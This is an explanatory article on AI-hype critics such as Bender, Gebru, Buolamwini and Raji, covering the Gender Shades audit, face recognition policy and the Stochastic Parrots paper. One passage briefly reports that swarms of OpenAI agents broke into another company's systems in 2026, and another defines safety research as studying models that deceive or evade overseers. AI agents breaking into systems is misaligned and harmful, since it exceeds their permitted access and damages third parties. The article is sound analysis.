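# Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and the critics of AI hype in policy debates

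## Who the critics are and what they argue

Emily M. Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, are the best-known members of a loose group of researchers who dispute what technology companies claim about artificial intelligence and how governments respond to those claims. They want lawmakers to address the harms AI systems already cause, such as wrongful arrest, discrimination, exploited labour and pollution, before speculative catastrophes. They also want lawmakers to stop relying on the companies that build AI to explain it to them. Their main opponents are researchers who take existential risk seriously, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control.

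### The people and their institutions

Bender has taught since 2003 at the University of Washington, where she directs a master's programme in computational linguistics, the study of how computers process language, according to the university's *Emily M. Bender* page. Between 2022 and 2025 she also served a term as president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the professional body of the field that produced today's chatbots, so she criticises the technology from inside that field. With the sociologist Alex Hanna she wrote *The AI Con*, a book against AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that exceed the evidence and serve those who make them. When the AI company Anthropic began trading on Wall Street in November 2026, Bender worried that the new money would steer officials towards hypothetical dangers, according to KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype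 masks real damage* (2026). She wanted policy debates to focus on people who live beside data centres or whose bosses think a machine can do their job.

Gebru, born in Ethiopia to a family of Eritrean origin, earned her doctorate at Stanford, studied algorithmic bias at Microsoft Research and then co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google dismissed her in December 2020. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a non-profit funded largely from outside the industry. The MacArthur Foundation's page *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists a grant of $800,000 in 2025. DAIR starts from the belief that "AI is not inevitable, its harms are preventable", and adds that AI can do good when a wider range of people shape it. It hires accordingly, listing alongside academics a former Amazon delivery driver and the lead organiser of Turkopticon, a group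 that defends people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Bender is a faculty affiliate and Hanna directs research.

On 30 September 2026 Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, a prize that a Stockholm foundation has given since 1980 for work towards a more just and peaceful world. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* that the foundation chose its four laureates from 200 nominations and praised Gebru for exposing harms that AI already causes, particularly to communities that face discrimination. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honours her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". The award is good evidence of her standing among people who care about human rights, but it doesn't show whether any government has followed her advice.

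Several others appear regularly in the same debates. Margaret Mitchell founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI group, according to MIT Technology Review's *Margaret Mitchell* page, and is now chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns for people harmed by automated systems. She first drew attention by showing that face-detection software could not find her face until she put on a white mask. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, specialises in algorithmic audits, which are outside tests of deployed systems for error or bias, usually done by comparing results across groups of people. The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, writes policy research and takes no corporate donations. Of this group, it works most closely with government. In 2021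 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, brought in the institute's leaders as advisers.

### Where they differ

These critics have shared employers, projects and prizes. Raji, for example, has worked with the Algorithmic Justice League, Google's Ethical AI team and AI Now, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Inioluwa Deborah Raji* page. A legislator who hears three of them agree has therefore not heard three independent opinions. But they also disagree on some points, including some that matter for policy.

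The critics differ over industry. Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that AI research had become "corporate-driven and sloppy", and that neither corporations nor the military should fund it. Mitchell works for an AI company. Buolamwini, in an interview with IEEE Spectrum (2024), gave engineers a business case to take to their employers: a tool that works badly for women or people of colour puts its maker at a disadvantage against competitors, and one that produces hate speech can drive away customers and recruits. Her advice assumes that companies can improve under pressure. Gebru wants to build research elsewhere and points to Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which makes tools for language revitalisation on a small budget with its own small computing cluster.

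They also want different outcomes. Raji begins from AI's "great potential" and asks what oversight would make wide adoption safe, according to the University of Chicago's abstract for her March 2026 lecture, *Beyond the Benchmarking Paradigm*. She wants incident reports, pilot experiments and audits whose findings carry legal consequences. Bender and Hanna cast doubt on the category of AI, writing of "so-called AI technologies" on their book's website. Raji might give a health department a plan for testing an AI system, while Bender might well give it reasons not to buy one.

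The critics differ less on extinction, but they still differ. In a quotation on the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Timnit Gebru* page, Gebru says she worries about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world. Buolamwini keeps the term "x-risk" but changes its meaning. She told IEEE Spectrum that she is concerned about the risk of being "excoded", her word for suffering harm from AI systems, and she includes slow deaths from lack of health care and housing. But she also named lethal autonomous weapons, which many people who worry about catastrophe would name too.

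Critics disagree about what hype means. In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that hype matters because it helps the industry concentrate power and resources, spread its products quickly and escape democratic control. He thinks most accounts miss this harm by treating hype as inaccuracy and prescribing better public understanding, and he calls instead for organised opposition. The difference has become more important as AI systems have improved. Critics who say that AI does not work have a weaker case each time it does, whereas Green's objection would hold even if every advertised capability were real.

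### Language models, "ethics" and "safety"

Most of the recent argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "the capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every fragment of text that might follow. Its predictions are nearly random early in training, but after each one the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. To write a paragraph, the trained model picks a fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually train it further, using examples and rewards for good answers, to follow instructions and complete tasks.

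Two of the critics' worries concern how language models learn to predict text. The first is that a model can do this without checking whether the text is true. In 2021 Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and a co-author called such a model a "stochastic parrot", one that strings together likely word sequences without reference to meaning. The second is that the training text is unrepresentative. Gebru argued in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that the internet over-represents the views of those who already dominate it, and that even Wikipedia is overwhelmingly Western and male. Neither point sets a limit on what a model can do. Predicting text very well may require a good understanding of what the text describes, and companies now connect models to software tools so that they can carry out long tasks on their own, as agents. Barrett (2026) recounts in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* how swarms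 of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

"AI ethics" and "AI safety" are labels for two research communities, though many researchers work in both. People in AI ethics study present harms and power, including who suffers from a biased hiring tool, who labels the training data and for what wage, and who decides whether a city buys the system. People in AI safety study dangerous behaviour and catastrophic risk, including whether a model deceives its users, evades its overseers, helps someone make a weapon or eventually escapes human control.

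Assigning present harms to AI ethics and future ones to AI safety no longer works well, if it ever did. The July break-in harmed an actual victim, and it was also the sort of event that safety researchers study. Barrett regards the apocalyptic talk of AI executives as misdirection, but mentions the break-in together with an Anthropic report on criminals and state-backed groups who used the company's models to design bombs and pathogens. Similarly, Leigh Phillips accepts in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that the hype exists, but thinks the dangers do too. He writes from the political left, where the critics have many of their allies and where many people dismiss alarm about AI as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the technology's power and so benefits the companies that sell it.

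### Three versions of the claim that present harms come first

The critics' central claim about priorities has at least three versions. Because these rest on different premises, an objection that refutes one may not apply to the others.

The moral version is that AI systems are hurting people now, and that governments should attend to those people first. In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), Buolamwini names Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, whom police falsely arrested after facial recognition misidentified them. Forbes Italia's *IA, tutti temono la fine dell'umanità* (2026) adds marginalised people who lose access to health care or housing because of biased software. One reply is that extinction would also kill people alive today, including those in the same communities, so the date of a harm cannot settle its priority. The moral version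 therefore needs a further premise. It might be that known victims take priority over possible ones, which is hard to defend when the possible victims are very numerous. Or it might be that a state that lets its police use a faulty tool owes something to the man it jailed. The second premise is easier to defend because it appeals to responsibility and doesn't require comparing numbers of victims.

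The evidential version of the argument is that present harms can be measured, unlike the probability of extinction. In *Actionable Auditing*, for example, Raji and Buolamwini remeasured the error rates of commercial face-analysis software on darker-skinned women some months after an earlier audit had named three companies, and found that those companies' rates had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. A lawmaker can set a threshold for such an error rate and check later whether the rule worked. Nobody can do this for the risk of human extinction, estimates of which rest on judgement and differ enormously between experts. But a risk that can't be measured may still be large. The distinction between measurable and unmeasurable harms also doesn't exactly match the one between present and future harms. Investigators can count break-ins by AI agents, while "harms to education", which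 Bender lists among present harms, are notoriously difficult to quantify.

The institutional version of the critique is that existing laws and regulators can already act on present harms. For example, users sued Facebook for collecting their face data without consent. Facebook settled for $650 million and, around the same time, deleted a billion faceprints, as Buolamwini reminded IEEE Spectrum. The claim relied on a 2008 Illinois privacy statute, so no legislature had to pass an AI act first. Raji lists other legal tools, including consumer protection, product liability, public procurement and anti-discrimination law. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru argued that executives market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation in order to avoid liability "through existing laws". She calls the result regulatory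 capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain.

If current law already covers present harms, a legislature, whose job is to make new law, might reasonably spend its time on dangers that no statute covers. The critics do not always address this objection. The best answer is that agencies need staff, money and political backing to enforce the law, and these are scarce. Whether talk of extinction uses them up is an empirical question, which became prominent in 2023 with an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Still, the institutional version is the easiest of the three for an opponent to accept, since someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten can also want the privacy regulator to enforce current law this year.

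### Four signs of policy influence

Supporters often describe the critics as influential, and opponents sometimes do so as a complaint. The word covers four things:

1. **Being invited to speak.** An official body asks a critic to testify, advise or attend.
2. **Being cited.** An official document names a critic's work.
3. **Having wording or a method adopted.** A law, standard or official test takes over language or a procedure that a critic devised.
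4. **Changing conduct.** A company or agency does something that it would not otherwise have done.

The critics have received many invitations to advise policymakers. Bender and Hanna's website describes Bender as "frequently consulted by policymakers", from city officials to the United Nations. The Algorithmic Justice League lists Buolamwini's place on President Biden's AI panel in June 2023. But officials can easily invite people without following their advice. They hold hearings partly to show that they have listened, and they invite people who contradict one another, so the guest list doesn't show whose advice they followed. Hugging Face's record of its policy work, for example, includes a statement by Mitchell for the US Senate's AI forums in November 2023 and one by the company's chief executive for the opening session two months earlier. Well-known people also receive invitations because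 of their fame, whether or not anyone acts on what they say.

Citations are only slightly better evidence of influence. A citation in a government report shows at most that someone on the staff knew of the paper, since the report may cite it to disagree with it, to fill out a literature survey, or to support a decision officials had already made.

When policymakers adopt a critic's wording, a researcher can trace it, provided the wording is distinctive and appeared in the critic's work first. But that wording may end up in a statute that nobody enforces. Changes in companies' conduct matter most, but they are the hardest to attribute to critics because companies act under many pressures at once. The *Dr Joy Buolamwini* page of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, where she is a fellow, says her research "compelled" three technology giants to stop selling facial recognition to the police.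 Establishing that would require knowing what other pressures those companies faced when they stopped.

When Raji repeated the face-analysis audit, she added two companies that the original had not tested, Amazon and Kairos, which allowed a comparison. According to her profile in Innovators Under 35, a list of young researchers and inventors, the three companies named in the first audit had improved dramatically, while the two new ones still had egregious gaps in accuracy between groups. Interviews at the three companies also indicated that the audit had led them to change how they trained their systems. Five companies make a small sample, and the two added later may have differed in other ways, but the contrast is much stronger evidence of influence than a seat on a panel. Later the same year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology added a test for racial bias to its own yearly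 audit of face recognition. The agency appears to have adopted her method, though the order of events alone cannot show that it took the idea from her.

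## The Gender Shades audit and the regulation of face recognition

Gender Shades, the 2018 audit that made Buolamwini and Gebru widely known, is the critics' best evidence that their research can change what companies do. Supporters also credit it with bans on police use of face recognition. That claim is harder to establish, because police surveillance already had many opponents and companies pulled back most from the technology during the protests of 2020.

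### How the audit worked

A gender classifier labels the person in a photograph male or female, while a face recognition system compares photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. Gender Shades tested only gender classifiers, and this later became the main point in a dispute with Amazon.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government set of test photographs, and 86.2% of Adience, another set that developers commonly used. A product could fail badly on darker-skinned women and still score well, because the tests included so few of them. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries where most people have either very dark or very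 light skin.

Buolamwini, Gebru and a third person then labelled each face by gender and skin type. They rated skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin colours. They took gender from names, titles and appearance, and used two categories because the products offered only two.

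In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ and counted the mistakes separately for four groups.

| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
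| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Newspapers usually compare an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These are the highest error rates for each group, and they come from different products, IBM's and Face++'s respectively. The comparison is still fair, since IBM's product alone had a gap of 34.4 percentage points between the two groups.

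IBM's results also show how a respectable average can hide such a gap. Of every 1,000 faces in the audit, about 213 belonged to darker-skinned women, and IBM's product got 74 of them wrong. It made 30 mistakes on 250 darker-skinned men, about 16 on 233 lighter-skinned women and one on 303 lighter-skinned men, for an overall error rate of roughly 12%. A buyer who knew only that the product was 88% accurate would not know that darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the faces, accounted for about 60% of its mistakes. The average also depends on who is in the test. With the same error rate for each group but IJB-A's mix of faces, only 4.4% of them darker-skinned women, IBM's overall error rate would fall to about 5%.

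Chance can't explain the result, because the set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to estimate IBM's error rate for them to within about six percentage points. Photo quality was a more serious concern, because the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, since its parliament had good portraits and members of many skin types. The pattern held there, with all of Microsoft's mistakes on darker-skinned women, 23.8% of whom it misclassified. Buolamwini and Gebru did not claim that skin colour itself caused the errors, since darker skin might go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data.

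### The retest and Amazon's objections

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before publication. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. Do (2019) reports that in August 2018 Raji, then an engineering student interning at MIT, ran the same portraits through the new versions. Microsoft had cut the gap between its best-served and worst-served groups from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, and Face++ from 33.7 to 3.6. IBM had only halved its gap, to 16.7. The researchers had not given the portraits to any company, so none of the three could simply have tuned its product to the test.

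Amazon and Kairos, which Raji and Buolamwini had added for comparison, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The researchers tested these two only once, so nobody can tell whether they had also improved over the same period. IBM's response is better evidence that public naming worked, because the company replied directly to the audit and supplied updated results when the study came out.

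Amazon disputed the findings in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud division, argued that the researchers had tested facial analysis, a different technology from facial recognition. He said they had used an outdated version of Amazon's product, Rekognition, and that Amazon advised police to accept a match only at 99% confidence. He also said Amazon's own test of a newer version had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

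Buolamwini replied that a company whose gender classifier was biased should not expect people to assume its other face products were fair. Later that month the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, told reporters that it did not use a confidence threshold. In April a group of AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, defended the audit and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. That summer Buolamwini told Congress that she had experienced "corporate hostility" for publishing research on bias in an existing product.

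Amazon was right that a high error rate in guessing gender does not show that a system will mistake one woman for another, the error that can lead to a wrongful arrest. But the company had no comparable public evidence that its matching was fair, and Buolamwini's inference was a good reason to test it. Settling the dispute required a large independent test of matching.

### What NIST found when it tested matching

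The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published such a test in December 2019. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) list two studies of gender classification among their motives: Buolamwini's thesis, from which Gender Shades grew, and the follow-up audit. They add that people had widely cited these studies against face recognition, although neither had tested it, and say that they set out to measure "analogous effects" in matching. They also cite a Georgetown University study of police use and several studies of matching itself. Their method differed from that of the audits, in that they grouped people by sex, age, and race or country of birth, and used photographs from police, visa and border records.

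The team ran 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. They counted false negatives, in which the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, separately from false positives, in which it matches photographs of two different people. They also distinguished one-to-one matching, which checks that a traveller is the person in the passport, from one-to-many searching, which looks for one face in a database.

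False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Rates were higher for women than for men, though sex made less difference than race. In US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters, although the team did not test causes.

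False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and in the mugshots white and African American people had the lowest rates, results that would surprise a reader who knew only Gender Shades. In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million mugshots, African American women had more false positives than other groups, according to NIST, but the differences were undetectable in a few highly accurate algorithms. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, so the test could not settle the argument about its product. The test did show that unequal error rates were common in matching, as Buolamwini had suspected, and that they were avoidable.

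A false positive rate that looks negligible can still cause many errors when the database is large. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives a hypothetical example in which software wrongly matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. The database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. A woman who is not in it is compared with the 20,000 women who are, so police who search for 1,000 such women can expect about 200 false matches. If they search for 1,000 men who are not in it, they can expect about eight.

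An operator can reduce false matches by requiring a higher similarity score, but the same requirement usually applies to everyone. Raising it to protect the group with the most false matches therefore makes the software miss more true matches in every group. Impostors could exploit separate requirements for each group by stealing a passport from someone in a group with a lower required score.

### Hearings, city bans and company moratoria

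The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on police face recognition in March 2017, before Gender Shades was published. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. The audits were thus one of several reasons for the committee to hold another hearing on 22 May 2019, where Buolamwini testified and asked for a moratorium on police use. Democrats and Republicans on the committee both favoured limits.

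Buolamwini testified again in June, before the House Science Committee, and covered much more than policing. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019) cited both audits and described Uber drivers whom identity checks had locked out of work. One transgender driver reported more than 100 checks in 18 months. Buolamwini called this burden "exclusion overhead", the extra time and effort people spend fitting into a system designed for others. The hearings show that legislators wanted to hear from her, but they did not lead Congress to pass a law limiting police use of face recognition.

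Cities acted sooner. San Francisco's supervisors voted to ban city agencies from using face recognition on 14 May 2019, eight days before Buolamwini first testified in the House. The ordinance cited the danger to civil liberties, the worsening of racial injustice and continuous government monitoring. At least the last of these would apply even to perfectly accurate software. Somerville and Oakland passed bans that summer. Boston followed in June 2020, and the sponsors of its ban made racial bias central to their case. The audits had made that argument easier to support, but local civil liberties groups had organised the campaigns.

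Washington State adopted the audit's method more directly. A March 2020 law required companies that sell face recognition to state and local agencies to open their products to independent tests for unfair differences between groups, including groups defined by skin tone. Microsoft, one of the three companies in the original audit, supported the law. The ACLU opposed it and wanted a moratorium.

Three large companies then withdrew from police sales within four days. On 8 June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition on 10 June and extended it indefinitely in 2021. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law governed it.

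The timing of these decisions suggests that Buolamwini's research did not compel them, although Oxford's institute says it did. Amazon had defended its product for 17 months after the follow-up audit. It changed course 16 days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, during the largest protests against police racism in decades. Krishna's letter opened with Floyd's death and the need for racial justice. He also called for bias testing that outsiders would audit, which is close to what the auditors had asked for. Most likely, the protests triggered the decisions, and the audits were part of why companies under pressure to do something about racism chose this product. Publicity about wrongful arrests cannot have been the trigger, because the press did not report the first widely known case, Robert Williams's in Detroit, until 24 June.

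The decisions also cost the companies little revenue. Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to US police, and police could still buy it from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI.

### The EU's limits on biometric identification

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned police from using real-time face recognition in public places since February 2025, with some exceptions. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. It allows searches of recorded footage but regulates them as high-risk.

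Gender Shades has a modest documentary link to the EU's AI Act. In its 2020 white paper on AI, an early step towards the Act, the European Commission cited the audit as an example of racial and gender bias in facial analysis. The Act's preamble also warns that technical inaccuracy can produce discriminatory results, particularly by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability.

But the preamble gives equal weight to the feeling of constant surveillance and its effect on people's willingness to demonstrate, an objection unrelated to error rates. European data protection authorities called for a general ban on these grounds in 2021, and the European Parliament later voted for a complete ban on real-time use. National governments, which wanted the technology for their police, won the exceptions. The audit probably strengthened one argument for the limits, but the limits seem unlikely to have been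 much weaker without it.

### Better software, wrongful arrests and weaker bans

Face recognition has improved greatly since 2019. In *Face Recognition*, a talk to engineers in June, Grother (2026) said that a search with a leading algorithm will succeed every time if the database contains a sufficiently recent photograph and the images are of reasonable quality. The caveats included twins and demographic differences. NIST reported in December 2025 that some developers had addressed the demographic differences, but that leading algorithms still generally produced more false positives for women and for Asian and African faces.

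The size of the problem depends heavily on the product. In NIST's test searches, one algorithm produced about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The test database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to err, but this explains only a small part of a 200-fold difference. False positives vary between groups even with good images, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, possibly because the training data under-represented a group. Poor photographs are therefore not the main cause, though they do raise false negatives, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin.

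Wrongful arrests have continued. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented US cases as of March 2026. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The true number could be higher because defendants often do not learn that police used the software. No error rate can be calculated because nobody knows how many searches police have run.

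The unequal error rates that NIST measured don't fully explain these arrests. In many investigations police set the software to return a fixed number of similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, every face on the list is wrong, whatever the person's race. Grother and colleagues note that differences in the algorithm's false positive rate then don't matter, and the outcome depends entirely on the human reviewer. People are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces, and here they must judge the most similar strangers the software could find among perhaps millions. Ordinary police work would have cleared Woodruff. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams was meant to prevent this failure, and it forbids police to arrest anyone on the basis of a face recognition result alone.

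Automatic alerts differ because the software decides whom to flag. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot alleged shoplifters, and its staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl after false matches. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission used existing consumer protection law to bar the chain from using the technology in stores for five years. The commission noted that false positive rates were higher in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. The case supports the critics' argument that regulators can often deal with present harms without a new AI statute.

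Several bans have expired or been loosened. California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. Virginia lifted its near-total ban on local police use that year. Police have also found ways around bans that remain. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Company promises have proved limited too. In 2023 IBM won a contract to build a biometric matching system for the British Home Office, despite its 2020 announcement.

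### Do audits make surveillance better?

Some opponents of face recognition think that audits such as Gender Shades help the companies and police they oppose. An audit identifies a defect, the company fixes it, and police get a more effective tool that can be presented as fair. There is good evidence for this view. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote in 2018 that companies should close the gaps in error rates, but their paper did not cover consent or redress. In 2019 IBM released a dataset of about a million faces, meant to make the technology fairer, which it had assembled from Flickr photographs without asking the people in them. Someone who objects to surveillance would count that as a new harm caused by the effort to reduce bias.

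Vendors have also begun to advertise fairness. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports that the company used NIST's figures in 2022 to present its product as more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competing algorithms. A 2022 Virginia law lets police use an algorithm that scores at least 98% for true matches in a NIST test and shows minimal variation between demographic groups. London's Metropolitan Police supported live face recognition by citing a 2023 test that found no significant racial difference at the settings it used.

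The auditors wanted more than accuracy. Buolamwini asked Congress for a moratorium, and the Algorithmic Justice League publishes a proposal she co-wrote for a federal office, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, to oversee face recognition. Microsoft's gender classifier is the strongest evidence against the objection, because it shows that a company can repair a product after an audit and still decide later that it should not sell it. Microsoft had almost eliminated the gap by August 2018, but in 2022 it announced that it would withdraw the feature, along with others that guessed people's age and emotions.

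The audits are probably not responsible for much of the improvement in surveillance either. Developers had strong commercial reasons to make matching more accurate, and NIST's regular rankings already rewarded them for it. The audits drew more attention to how errors fell on different groups. A person police will search for anyway is better off if the software is less likely to confuse her with somebody else.

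However, the objection is right about arguments for bans. A city that bans face recognition because it misidentifies Black women has a reason to lift the ban when a vendor shows that its product no longer does. But better software strengthens the case for a ban meant to keep police from tracking everyone who attends a demonstration.

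## The Stochastic Parrots paper and Gebru's dismissal from Google

Gebru lost her job at Google over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. In that paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed existing research on large language models, without adding new measurements, and asked whether the models had become too big. BERT, which Google had built into its search engine, had 340 million adjustable numbers. Switch-C, the newest Google model in the survey, had about 1.6 trillion. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned about the cost of such models, the views in their training text, datasets too large for anyone to document, and fluent output that readers would mistake for speech with intent behind it. Researchers can now check most of those warnings, and the results are mixed.

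### What large models cost and who pays

Bender and colleagues wanted developers to consider environmental impact first. Their main figures came from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that training one translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. Almost all of the 284 tonnes came from neural architecture search, in which software tries many designs for a model and keeps the best. Strubell's team also calculated that a gain of 0.1 points on a standard translation score could cost $150,000 in computing.

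The 284-tonne estimate was far too high. In April 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported that the search had emitted about 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Strubell's team had assumed less efficient equipment than Google used, and did not know that the search had run on a small stand-in for the full model. Patterson's co-authors included Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, who had objected to how Gebru's paper treated energy use. Google had the stronger case on this number, but outsiders could not have corrected it from what the company had published.

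The broader claim, that ever larger models would need more energy to train, has held up. Meta estimated that training its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 emitted 8,930 tonnes, 31 times Strubell's mistaken figure, before counting Meta's purchases of renewable power.

A text request to an AI model uses much less energy than many people assume. Google reports a median of 0.24 watt-hours, Microsoft a median of 0.31 and OpenAI an average of 0.34. A third of a watt-hour would run a 10-watt light bulb for two minutes. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) checks these disclosures against a bottom-up model of energy use, which gives a similar median of 0.297. According to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, several published estimates of 1 to 2.25 watt-hours were 4 to 20 times too high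 because they left out basic savings that companies use. One of these is batching, in which a server handles many requests at once.

But a typical request is a poor guide to total energy use. The bottom-up model's mean was 0.797 watt-hours per request, well above its median, because a minority of long tasks use much more energy than the rest. The total should be calculated from the mean, which gives about 800 megawatt-hours for a billion daily requests. The median would give only about 300.

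Long tasks are also becoming more common. Energy use rises roughly in line with the amount of text a model produces, and "reasoning" models produce a lot of text before they answer. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests on consumer hardware, a small reasoning model used about one watt-hour per prompt, 36 times as much as an even smaller model without reasoning. The reasoning model wrote nearly four times as much text, and its larger size accounts for much of the remaining difference. *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) repeats an estimate of more than 33 watt-hours for a long prompt to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. That is about a hundred times the paper's figure for an ordinary GPT-4o query, but the o3 estimate is second-hand and much less certain than the estimates for short requests.

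Bender and colleagues had warned that running a model might eventually use far more energy than training it. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. Google reported that its emissions rose 48% between 2019 and 2023, which it blamed mainly on data centres and its supply chain. The efficiency gains that Dean pointed to were real, but use grew faster. A few chatbot questions a day use too little electricity to worry about, but a county asked to host a data centre has good reason to worry about how much it will use.

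The claim about who suffers the environmental damage is harder to test. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, or in flooded parts of Sudan, to bear the environmental effects of English-language models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Poor countries do suffer most from climate change, but language models contribute so little to it that nobody could trace a flood to them. The point about languages is also somewhat dated, since Google Translate added Dhivehi in 2022. Local pollution is better evidence for their view. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data centre with dozens of gas turbines, which it ran for months before the county granted a permit. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry.

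"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also predicted that high costs would limit who could do research, and this has happened with the most advanced models. Stanford's AI Index estimated that the computing to train GPT-4 cost $78 million, which no university could match. Academics can still study models that companies release for anyone to download, but they do not decide what those companies build.

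### Whose views the training text contains

Bender and colleagues argued that each step in assembling a dataset from the whole web favours people who are already dominant, although developers often assumed that such a dataset would represent everyone. Younger people and those in rich countries are more likely to be online. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Filtering then removes more people's writing. To clean a dataset called C4, Google's researchers discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex. Bender and colleagues expected this to suppress text from online spaces that LGBTQ people had built for themselves.

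Later in 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues tested C4 and found much the same problem. The word list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. It removed 42% of the documents that their software classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% for white American English.

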